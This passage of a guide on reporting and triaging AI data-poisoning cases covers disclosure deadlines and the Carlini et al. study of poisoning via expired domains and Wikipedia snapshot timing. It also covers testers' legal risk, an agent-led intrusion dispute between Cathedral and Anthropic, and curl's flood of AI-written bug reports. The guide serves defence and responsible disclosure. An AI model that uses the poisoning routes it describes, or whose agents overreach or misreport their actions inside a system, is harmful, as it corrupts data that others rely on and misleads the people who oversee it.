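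Poisoning can also affect several companies whose models learned from or searched the same source, and they won't all finish their repairs at the same time. If one company publishes early, the others' users may be exposed. Longpre and Appel warn of this risk for any flaw shared by several AI systems. They propose a central body that would send each report to everyone affected, set the time before publication and handle requests for extensions. CERT/CC could play this role for poisoning with a clear security effect, although it can decline cases.

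Project Zero tries to avoid sharing its reports with third parties before publication, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. That is a reason to tell only the companies that need to act, but when three chatbots are using the same page, those include the company behind each one.

If the poison is in a closed model's weights, 90 days may be too short for a full repair. The developer has to reproduce the problem, find the data responsible, retrain or replace the model, and test the result. CERT/CC's allowance for hard changes is a better precedent than Project Zero's 14 extra days. The developer may be able to protect users sooner by filtering certain outputs or withdrawing the model from risky uses. The reporter can therefore ask for a temporary measure within the normal deadline and allow longer for the full repair.

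Publicity is also riskier for a backdoor than for an ordinary software flaw. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help, because they normally need several flaws and a lot of extra work to build a reliable attack. It also notes that opportunistic attackers prefer flaws that need very little extra work. A backdoor needs very little, since anyone who can get the trigger phrase into the model's input can use it.

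A public report can add to the problem. A page that prints a trigger beside the bad output resembles a poisoned training example, and news sites may copy it many times. A report that repeats a false claim also gives chatbots another source for it, and a chatbot may miss the sentence explaining that the claim is false.

Publicity can help in other cases, such as when a chatbot repeats a lie because no reliable page covers the subject. A clear correction gives the chatbot a reliable page to find. It is therefore worth publishing a statement such as "The Tarnwick kettle has not been recalled", preferably from the manufacturer, even before the chatbot company replies.

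### Telling ten datasets about a weakness

The best-documented disclosure of a data poisoning problem shows that much can change before publication, but not everything. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for an outsider to get bad material into popular training data.

One attack used expired web domains. Many image datasets, like LAION-5B, are only lists of captions and web addresses, so anyone training on one has to download the images. If a domain has expired since the maintainers made the list, an attacker can buy it and put different images there. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each have hundreds of millions of images.

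"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" showed that attackers could already poison datasets through expired domains, without poisoning anyone else's data. The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, logged the requests and returned a "not found" error every time. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its previous owner. To test the effect on a model, the researchers replaced images only in their own copy of LAION-400M. Changing 1,000 images per target was enough to make a model mislabel six of ten chosen pictures.

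The other attack used Wikipedia's snapshots, which preserve a bad edit even if editors remove it minutes later. The copying software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the researchers could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach most articles. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the bad edit. From these findings, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, although limits on editing would probably have prevented an attack that large. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits to test this.

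Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten image datasets and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, for each image, so that the downloading software could reject any image that had changed. Six of the ten datasets began publishing hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains, and published backup hashes for the datasets where they had nearly original images.

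Before "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" came out, researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, received its analysis of the site and acknowledged the weakness. The paper recommends copying articles in a random order, or holding each snapshot back and applying corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reversions that arrive in time from 50% to 90%.

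Websites often resize or recompress images for innocent reasons, so a harmless image can fail a hash check. Of the 3.3 million original images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Strict checking would have discarded most of the usable images. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

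Hashes can't repair a copy that somebody has already downloaded, and they don't help with a general web crawl such as Common Crawl, because nobody has a trusted original to compare it with. Three more large datasets came out without hashes after the researchers first published their paper. The researchers had told every known maintainer, but their warning hadn't reached the people building new datasets.

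The Wikipedia recommendations also seem to have had limited effect. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a decision in January 2026 to introduce a new snapshot system and stop the mid-month copies. Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer chances each year, but the Foundation described the new files as more stable and did not connect the change with poisoning. Some users complained that the missing mid-month copy had broken their work without warning. Maintainers of shared data have to consider such users before making even a simple security change.

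This case involved a weakness, not poison already planted. The researchers had looked for past attacks and found none, which made waiting easier to justify. They were also experts, mostly at large companies and universities, who could write the repair themselves. Volunteers can still copy their approach by proving the risk without causing harm, contacting everyone who maintains an affected source and suggesting a specific repair. Publishing was the only way to warn maintainers the researchers didn't know about.

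### When to publish

An early warning is most useful when people can act on it, such as by deleting a model file or checking an answer elsewhere, but technical details are best delayed when they would let someone carry out an attack. A reporter can often do both by publishing a short warning first and the details later, as Project Zero now does. Even a short warning can be risky if it names a backdoored file, because a skilled person may be able to run a scanner on the file and recover part of the trigger. It is therefore best to get the file taken down before announcing anything.

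Nobody has tested which deadline works best for poisoning. A reasonable rule, adapted from the software terms, is:

1. If people are already coming to harm, give the recipient up to seven days, then publish a warning that names the product or file and tells users how to protect themselves. Leave out the trigger.
2. If nobody is coming to harm but the details would enable an attack, keep them private for 45 days when the recipient can remove a page or file, and for 90 days when the poison is in a closed model's weights. Allow more time only if the recipient gives a date and protects users in the meantime.
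3. If the claim is already public and the details wouldn't help an attacker, publish a correction whenever it is ready.

If the recipient refuses to act, waiting longer achieves little. Project Zero publishes the details when a company says it won't fix a flaw. For poisoning, the reporter should publish everything except a working trigger, which should be withheld while people are still using affected copies.

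The reporter should have repeatable results before naming a suspect page or file in public. A false alarm could damage an honest uploader's reputation, and a correction may reach fewer people than the original warning. Bounty rules may also restrict publication, so the reporter should read them before agreeing to a deadline.

In the kettle example, the volunteer can send the report and publish a correction on the same day. The correction should begin by saying that there was no recall. It should not copy the blog's unusual phrases, because that could make it easier for a chatbot to confuse the two pages.

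Reporting the model file that writes password-leaking code takes more care. The volunteer reports it privately to Hugging Face and, once the site has disabled it, publishes the file's name and fingerprint so that people who have downloaded it can delete their copies. The volunteer tells the original model's developer and CERT/CC what the trigger is but leaves it out of the public notice. If Hugging Face hasn't acted after seven days and the file is already leaking people's passwords, the volunteer should publish the warning anyway.

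## Legal risk for people who test and report

An outsider who asks a chatbot ordinary questions and reports the answers privately takes very little legal risk. The risk rises when testers enter systems they have no permission to use, download illegal material, or put false text where other people will read it. For most kinds of testing, testers are much more likely to lose their accounts than to be prosecuted.

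This section is general information, not legal advice. Laws differ between countries, and anyone who plans to do more than question a public chatbot should ask a local lawyer first.

### Activities ranked by risk

| Activity, from safest to riskiest | Law or contract at stake | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages | The site's terms, and copyright if the reader republishes them | Usually none, though a site may block automated copying |
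| Prompting a model heavily | The company's usage policy and rate limits | A temporary limit, a warning or a closed account |
| Breaking the terms of use | Contract law | A closed account, and very occasionally a lawsuit |
| Downloading a suspect dataset or model | Copyright, licences, data protection and laws against possessing certain material | Usually none, unless the download contains something illegal |
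| Probing a company's systems | Computer-crime law | A closed account or a lawyer's letter, and sometimes a police investigation |
| Planting a test poison | Computer-crime law, fraud, defamation and the site's terms | A ban and public criticism, and possibly liability for any harm |

The ranking assumes that the tester finds nothing unexpected. Downloading a dataset that contains images of child sexual abuse can put the tester at greater legal risk than anything else in the table.

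Reading public pages is legally safe almost everywhere. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a US appeals court found in 2022 that copying public profiles probably didn't break the federal computer-crime statute. hiQ still lost later that year because its automated copying broke LinkedIn's user agreement. A volunteer who reads ten pages a day by hand shouldn't need to worry about either ruling.

Heavy prompting is more likely to cause trouble, because someone hunting for a backdoor can look like an attacker. Both may send odd phrases hundreds of times and ask for dangerous output. Shayne Longpre, the lead author of FLARE-AI, said in his talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that researchers fear losing their accounts, and that this has happened at many companies. For example, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce scenes from films,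 and banned him again when he opened a new account.

Typical terms of use forbid automated copying of answers, reverse engineering and getting around usage limits. A tester who reaches the limit on a free account can wait or pay for API access, but opening more accounts to keep testing would break such terms. Lawsuits over terms are rare, but X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over research that criticised the site, partly because of how the group had collected its data. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. Defending against even a weak claim like this one can cost more than most volunteers can afford.

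Testers can also lose their evidence if their account is closed. They should save their prompts and the answers outside the chatbot as they go, and avoid testing from an account they need for work.

### United States law

The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has, and separately forbids damaging a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the rule about exceeding access. It held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate in a police database for money had not broken the statute, because he was entitled to use the database, although not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, someone who asks a chatbot strange questions from their own account is probably using access they already have, but someone who tricks it into revealing another customer's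 files probably isn't.

In May 2022 the Justice Department announced a policy of not charging people under the statute for good-faith security research. To qualify, testers must aim to find or fix a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security. Under the policy, prosecutors also should not bring charges just because someone broke a public website's terms of use.

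This policy offers useful protection, but it doesn't change the statute. A later administration could withdraw it, and state prosecutors don't have to follow it. A company can also sue under the statute if it has lost at least $5,000. The policy may not protect people who test for poisoning, because it covers security flaws and a chatbot that repeats a false product recall may not have one. CyberScoop reports that the bug bounty platform HackerOne has tried to address this problem by drafting a similar promise for companies to make to AI researchers.

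Copyright law may also put testers at legal risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In October 2024 the Librarian renewed an exemption for good-faith security research but refused a new one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office, which advises the Librarian, agreed that the research was important but concluded that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201.

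The refusal therefore didn't make it illegal to question a chatbot. An exemption probably wouldn't have helped anyone whose account a company had closed. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### British and EU law

Britain gives testers less protection. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and it has no defence for research in the public interest. In 2020, the CyberUp Campaign, which wants to reform the Act, found that 80% of security professionals worried about prosecution for doing their jobs, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly.

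The UK government promised researchers a defence under cybercrime law in December 2025 and announced a bill in May 2026. However, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that the defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming it was real. They would also have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which only about 300 people have.

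Hardly any volunteers would qualify under the plan, and people don't find poisoning by scanning. The rule about stopping would also conflict with companies' usual demand for proof before they act. The Record's sources said that the plan didn't address tests by AI agents. The government was reportedly concerned that a broad defence would protect criminals. The plan was still a proposal in May 2026, and it won't protect testers in Britain unless it becomes law.

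One researcher told The Record about raising a concern with a senior police officer after getting into a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer replied that prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may well be right, but a researcher can't show an informal assurance to an insurer or a court.

Minimum EU rules from 2013 require member countries to treat serious unauthorised access and interference with data as crimes. According to their preamble, breaking a website's terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. A later cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires each country to appoint a coordinator to accept vulnerability reports, including anonymous ones. It encourages but doesn't require countries to protect researchers from prosecution.

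Progress has been uneven. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reported in July 2026 that the European Commission was taking Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court for failing to notify it of national laws implementing NIS2. Researchers in some of these countries may still have some protection. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind Peer Nations* lists France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany and Portugal among the countries that have updated their computer-crime laws.

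Portugal adopted its defence in December 2025. Researchers must be looking only for flaws they didn't create, do no more than necessary, and promptly tell the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They can't seek a profit beyond their normal pay, and the law rules out methods such as phishing, installing malware and altering data. A researcher who finds a way into a store of training data could probably meet these conditions, but one who adds a poisoned file to prove the point could not.

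### Material that is illegal to possess

A tester's good intentions matter much less when possessing the material is itself a crime. In Britain it is illegal to make, possess or distribute images of child sexual abuse, including images made by AI, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. US law also forbids possession, with a narrow defence for someone who has fewer than three images, promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, and shows them to nobody else.

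These laws make image datasets the most dangerous kind to download. A volunteer can search the captions in a dataset such as LAION-5B without fetching any pictures, but software that downloads the images may save illegal ones to the volunteer's disk before anyone has looked at them. Checking the images is best left to an organisation with legal permission and databases of known abuse material. Even taking a screenshot of an illegal image as evidence creates another copy.

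A new British offence could affect people who scan models. Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to possess anything "made or adapted" to create child sexual abuse images, expressly including programs and electronic information. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence had not come into force as of August 2026.

Someone who downloads hundreds of altered image models to look for backdoors could end up with one of these. They have a defence if they can prove they didn't know what the file was and had no reason to suspect it. Another defence covers people who can prove they possessed the file to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Ministers will also be able to permit "relevant organisations" to possess such models for testing, but this won't help someone working alone. A model's name, description and user comments may give a volunteer reason to suspect it, so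 they are worth reading before downloading.

Text can also create legal risk. In Britain it is an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Academic research and journalism can qualify, but a private hobby may be harder to justify. For ordinary text datasets, copyright and privacy laws are more likely to matter, especially if the volunteer publishes large extracts, though a short quotation is usually enough for a report.

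### Planting a test poison

Posting a harmless false text to prove that a model is open to poisoning is the hardest kind of test to defend, even if it seems like the quickest. The tester creates the problem and may not be able to undo it by deleting the page.

Courts don't appear to have decided whether publishing a page that a crawler later copies can be a computer crime. The US statute covers intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by sending information, and damage includes harm to the integrity of data. The Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a program or the reliability of data, and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. A prosecutor could argue that poisoning fits both descriptions. The tester could answer that they only published a page on their own site and that the company chose to copy it. That answer would be much weaker if the tester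 had slipped bad code into a shared project or submitted dishonest ratings to a company.

In practice, the consequences have usually come from the communities that testers deceived. In 2021 the maintainers of the Linux operating system learned that University of Minnesota researchers had submitted deliberately flawed code to see whether reviewers would catch it. The maintainers banned the whole university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew their paper. In 2025 Reddit threatened legal action after University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments in a debate forum to see whether they changed people's minds. The researchers agreed not to publish their results. Neither team was trying to poison a model, but both experimented on volunteers or ordinary users without asking them.

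Testers can get the same evidence in better ways. Carlini et al. and Zhang et al. altered only their own copies of the data. A volunteer can paste a page into a chatbot with and without the false sentence and compare the answers.

Some questions about commercial search need a live page. The least harmful approach is to use a site the tester owns and an invented subject that nobody could rely on, never a real person, medicine or investment. The tester should get an ethics review if one is available, tell the company in advance, and take the page down afterwards. The company's permission covers only its own systems, so it doesn't entitle the tester to post on Reddit or edit Wikipedia.

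### Naming a culprit

Publishing a report can carry more legal risk than testing. Defamation means making a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and "this blogger poisoned ChatGPT" accuses the blogger of deliberate wrongdoing. In the United States, a private person who sues over a matter of public concern generally must prove that the statement was false and the publisher was at least careless. A public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it was true.

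English law is harder on publishers. A person suing has to show serious harm to their reputation, and a business has to show serious financial loss. The publisher then normally has to prove that the statement was true or rely on another defence, such as honest opinion or the public interest. EU countries had until May 2026 to let courts quickly dismiss clearly unfounded claims against people who speak out on public matters, but the EU rules only cover cross-border cases.

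Claims about intent usually have the weakest evidence in a poisoning case, so they are the riskiest to publish. In the Tarnwick kettle example, the volunteer can safely write that a blog post reported a recall, that the manufacturer denies it, and that a chatbot repeated the claim in 34 of 50 answers. Writing that a competitor paid for the post would require separate evidence. Adding "allegedly" doesn't remove the risk, because courts consider what readers would understand from the whole statement.

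Defamation law can apply to private reports too. American and English courts give more protection to honest reports sent to someone with a good reason to receive them, such as a chatbot company's security team. This is another reason to report privately first and keep guesses about the culprit out of public posts.

### What safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith research. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the disclosure policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. That is roughly 54 of the 264 companies they studied, or one in five. The companies that have thought most about AI flaws are therefore the most likely to protect people who report them, but a volunteer dealing with a smaller company will probably find no such promise.

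Policies are often vague about what the law requires. Among those that didn't mention AI, 36% required researchers to comply with the law, but three-quarters of these didn't specify any particular law. Some policies also exclude people from certain countries. Volunteers should check whether they are excluded before testing, because they may not be able to rely on the rest of the policy if they are.

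Whether a company's safe harbour covers AI research depends on its wording. HackerOne offers companies two standard texts. The older one covers testing of websites, software and other traditional systems, and new programmes adopt it by default. The other, launched in January 2026, is for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It covers tests of a model's behaviour, unintended outputs and ways around its safety rules, even if they don't count as traditional security research. Companies have to opt in to it, so someone testing for poisoning may not be protected even if a company's HackerOne page has a safe-harbour badge. Adopting either text doesn't change which systems a programme allows people to test (HackerOne, *Safe Harbor*).

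HackerOne recommends that companies protect research done before a report arrives, never withdraw protection retroactively, and not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice among security researchers. HackerOne also recommends that testers ask about borderline tests before running them. It is paid to run vulnerability-reporting programmes, so it benefits when more companies adopt them, but its recommendations would fix weaknesses in many policies.

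Other companies write their own terms. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harming IBM, individuals or the public. GitHub, which hosts code, promises not to sue or contact the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its policy.

A company's promise not to sue testers doesn't bind anyone else. If a tester finds a flaw in GitHub that also affects a supplier, the supplier can still sue. Before GitHub shares details of the report, it asks the supplier to promise not to take legal action, and it doesn't reveal the tester's identity without written permission. A company's promise also doesn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, although it is strong evidence that the tester had permission. Nor does it cover websites that the model reads, so an AI company can't give a tester permission to break into someone else's blog, even if the blog is suspected of carrying planted text.

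### The argument over wider protection

Longpre and colleagues have argued that AI companies should protect independent researchers more broadly. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, wrote that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Companies give special access to some researchers of their choosing. Longpre says this leaves out many people and discourages work on certain problems, partly because researchers may hope to work at those companies. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

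Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. The promise about accounts matters more to most volunteers, but it is harder for companies to keep because their systems often have to decide whether to block someone before anyone can ask about their intentions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a proper appeal after a ban. An appeal would be more useful to a volunteer who has no university to vouch for them.

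Companies have reasonable grounds for some limits on testing. An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and the two may send identical prompts. Tests can slow a service down or expose customers' data, and one policy that Piao and colleagues quote forbids anything that could harm the company's language models. Some companies also see little security risk in certain AI problems. Google, for instance, says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. These concerns justify rules about customers' data and the volume of testing, but not a ban on someone who asked 50 questions about a kettle. A company could easily say so in its policy.

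### The Cathedral dispute

A tester and a company can disagree about whether a test followed the rules, as the security startup Cathedral and Anthropic did in October 2026. Cathedral had used AI agents to test Anthropic under the company's bug bounty. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours.

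*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays Washington Post reporting, gives both companies' accounts of what the agents reached. Cathedral wrote in its draft report that they had reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said the agents had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or its model weights.

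According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, failed, and then turned to the outside business tools. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's rules, not truthfully disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the threat to national security. Cathedral said it had followed best practice in security research and kept its data access to an absolute minimum.

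Cathedral found a real problem. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Washington Post and said that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. But finding a serious flaw doesn't prove that the tester stayed within the rules. Only the two companies have the full record of what the agents did, so outsiders can't tell whose account of the test is right. Both also had something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic had just suffered an embarrassing intrusion.

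Anthropic also told federal officials about the intrusion, so a test under a bounty can still come to the authorities' attention. Volunteers looking for poisoning should rarely need to enter a company's internal systems. If a test unexpectedly opens one, the safest course is to stop at once, leave the data alone and tell the company exactly what happened. A log of every step, including those taken by an AI agent, gives the tester evidence if the company later disputes the account. The tester also needs a supplier's permission before testing its software.

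## Sorting the reports that come in

A team that receives reports of suspected poisoning has to find the real cases among honest mistakes, duplicates and invented evidence. Because AI companies publish little about how they do this, much of what is known about sorting reports comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Curl has about 30 billion installations, according to *The pressure* (2026), a blog post by its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg.

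### From arrival to reply

Sorting a report takes seven steps, each with a decision to make:

1. Acknowledge the report. A person confirms that it has arrived and checks whether anyone could be coming to harm now. If so, it goes to the front of the queue.
2. Remove duplicates. The team looks for earlier reports of the same claim, page or trigger. It merges any match into the existing case but keeps the date and the count, because several people independently getting the same false answer is evidence.
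3. Reproduce the problem. The team repeats the reporter's prompts in fresh sessions, along with control questions. If the bad answer recurs clearly more often than errors on the controls, the case continues. If not, the team asks for any missing details, then files the report with other weak ones on the same topic.
4. Locate the cause. The team turns search off, checks which pages the chatbot retrieved and searches the training data for the claim's distinctive details. It then decides whether the problem comes from a page, the weights, an altered copy of the model or an ordinary error.
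5. Rate the severity. The team considers the harm to one user, the likely number of users and how easily someone could cause the problem again.
6. Assign the repair. One team takes it on and sets a date.
7. Reply. The reporter learns whether the team accepted the report, why, and how to object.

Acknowledging a report quickly takes little effort. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that someone on curl's security team replied to a new report within an hour on average. Checking whether the report was right took anywhere from hours to several days.

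An AI company can catch some fake reports more easily than curl can. If the reporter supplies a conversation ID, the company can compare the report with its own record of the chat. curl has no such record. In May 2025 it received a convincing attack report that included faked output from a debugging tool and named a function that didn't exist. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

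Reporters often exaggerate severity, especially when a higher rating pays more, so the team should make the final decision. curl uses four levels, which a team could adapt to poisoning:

- Critical: a trigger makes a product leak private data or run an attacker's commands.
- High: the chatbot gives dangerous advice in answer to ordinary questions.
- Medium: a false claim could cost users money or seriously damage a person or business.
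- Low: a false claim concerns an obscure subject and has little effect.

The false recall of the Tarnwick kettle would get a low rating, or a medium one if the manufacturer was losing significant sales. A false recall of a popular car seat would deserve a higher rating.

The reply should include the reasons for a rejection, as curl's policy requires. Recording those reasons also helps if the reporter appeals. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) describes a reporter who wanted a CVE, a standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for something curl had fixed as an ordinary bug. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026. Each time, curl sent nearly the same answer and a link to the original discussion. MITRE agreed with curl on 24 June.

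Poisoning reports have no equivalent appeal, but a company can ask someone who didn't make the first decision to review an objection. curl also lets anyone comment on its public assessments. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) says the team will reconsider a rating if someone makes a convincing argument.

### Who owns a poisoning case

The security, search and training teams could each have a reason to take a poisoning case or pass it on. The security team usually receives the report but may be unable to change the search system or the training data. A sensible rule is to assign the repair to the team that can remove the cause, and to keep one named person on the security team responsible for the case until the reporter gets a final answer.

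| What the tests show | Who repairs it | First protective step |
|---|---|---|
| The false answer disappears with search off | Search team | Block the page |
| The false answer persists with search off | Training team | Filter the answer or return to an earlier model |
| A trigger causes a security problem | Security team leads, training team repairs the weights | Block the trigger or disable the affected feature |
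| Only someone else's altered copy has the problem | Security team contacts the host | Ask the host to disable the file |
| The cause is still unclear | Security team keeps the case | Limit the harm while testing continues |

The kettle case goes to the search team, because turning search off reduced the false answers to about the level of the controls. When a claim depends on both training and retrieval, the search team should block the page first, but the training team needs its own task and deadline. Otherwise the company may close the case when the page disappears, even though the claim is still in the weights.

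Finding the cause may take weeks, and the security team shouldn't wait that long to protect users. It also shouldn't send the case to another team just to get it out of the queue. If the tests are inconclusive after two working days, for example, the named person can call the three teams together to agree on the next test.

### curl's flood of reports

curl launched its bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019, with rewards from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By the time the bounty ended, it had produced 87 confirmed flaws and paid over $100,000. For years, more than 15% of the reports were real. In 2025 this confirmed rate fell below 5%.

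*Death by a thousand slops* (2025), another of Stenberg's posts, estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "slop", meaning careless AI-generated reports. Other reports were also bad, but the team couldn't confidently blame AI for them. Stenberg tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning them did little because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2025, curl received 12 reports through HackerOne in one week that month and confirmed none of them, although some good ones arrived by email.

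curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved its reports to GitHub. GitHub sent the full text of private reports by email, gave the team nowhere to discuss them without the reporter, and had no way to label reports or publish rejected ones. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. A team handling poisoning reports should check its own system for the same faults, since an emailed report could leak a working trigger.

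The reports that followed were more numerous and much better. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the confirmed rate had returned to about 15–16%. Nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. A new report arrived every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 April 2026. By June, the project expected to publish more than 70 flaws that year.

curl closed its inbox for the whole of July, except to customers with paid support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency arose, although he couldn't yet rule out that attackers had benefited. The expected backlog didn't appear either. Seven reports arrived in the first week of August, of which the team had confirmed one by that weekend, according to Stenberg's weekly emails from August 2026.

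The quiet ended on 15 September, when an AI scanner run by Anthropic found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. In October, about ten new reports a day arrived for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026.

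Because of that surge, curl has also told people since 26 October to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, and it keeps only the more serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. Each report will take as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share it. An AI company could also handle reports of misleading public web pages in the open, but never reports of a working trigger.

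In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* says the curl team classed five as real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw described in the report.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed | Reward offered |
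|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Varied | Above 15% | Yes |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | Yes |
| One week in December 2025 | 12 on HackerOne | None | Yes |
| April 2026 | One every 20 hours | About 15–16% | No |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 | No |
| Anthropic's batch, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | No |

The November batch may be the best guide to what AI tools will send to an inbox for poisoning reports. Most of its findings were accurate but weren't vulnerabilities. A tool that questions chatbots all day could likewise accurately report thousands of false answers that nobody planted. The team would still have to find the few false answers that had a suspicious source.

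The team can ask reporters to put a short summary in their own words ahead of any generated text, and judge each report by whether its evidence is sound. Rejecting every report written with AI wouldn't solve the problem. Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and an AI scanner found the year's most serious flaw.

### Did removing the money help?

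Stenberg suspected that the rewards were attracting bad reports, which largely disappeared after curl stopped paying. But the timing is weak evidence that the rewards were the cause. On 4 February, four days after the bounty ended, he said that early data suggested it "may not make much difference". Reports fell sharply later that month, but curl had also moved to GitHub, and some reporters may not have known where to submit them.

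Other projects' experience also suggests that money wasn't the whole cause. Ruby, Node and Rails paid bounties over the same period without a similar rise in reports. After Stenberg's talk in February, an audience member said reports to their project had risen 600% even though it had never offered a bounty.

Better AI tools are a more convincing explanation for the rise in good reports than the removal of rewards, which may discourage bad reports but doesn't help anyone find a real flaw. In April, maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Linux and Firefox, told Stenberg they were seeing the same change. The number of reports to curl then fell in August and surged in October, with no change in rewards.

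Google's experience is a reason not to dismiss the role of money completely. On 1 October 2026, Google partly froze its open-source bounty, which offered rewards and is separate from its AI programme. It said that the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

Google had first tried stricter rules. In March it began requiring stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for some lesser flaws, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). By then it was receiving reports with invented explanations of flaws, as well as reports of real coding mistakes in parts of programs that never run.

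Google's programme, which paid, was still getting mostly invalid reports in October, while curl, which didn't pay, had seen almost no slop since the spring. But the two may count reports differently. Google might call a harmless coding mistake invalid, whereas curl counts it as an ordinary bug. By the stricter standard, 40 of the 45 findings in Anthropic's batch would also be invalid.

Most likely, better tools produced the good reports and ending the rewards removed some of the bad ones. curl's figures can't show how much each contributed, because the project changed its rewards and its reporting system at the same time, just as the tools were improving. An AI company could learn more by changing only the reward for one kind of report.

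### The cost of a confirmed flaw

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg estimates that each report takes up three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours each. That comes to between 1.5 and 12 person-hours. Dividing by the confirmed rate gives the cost of finding one real flaw:

| Confirmed rate | Reports per real flaw | Person-hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | About 7 | 10 to 80 |
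| 5% | 20 | 30 to 240 |
| 1% | 100 | 150 to 1,200 |

The first two rows match curl's good and bad periods. The last row is hypothetical, but a poisoning inbox could easily do that badly if it accepted every strange answer. The figures exclude repair time, assume that good and bad reports take equally long to check, and rest on one person's rough estimate.

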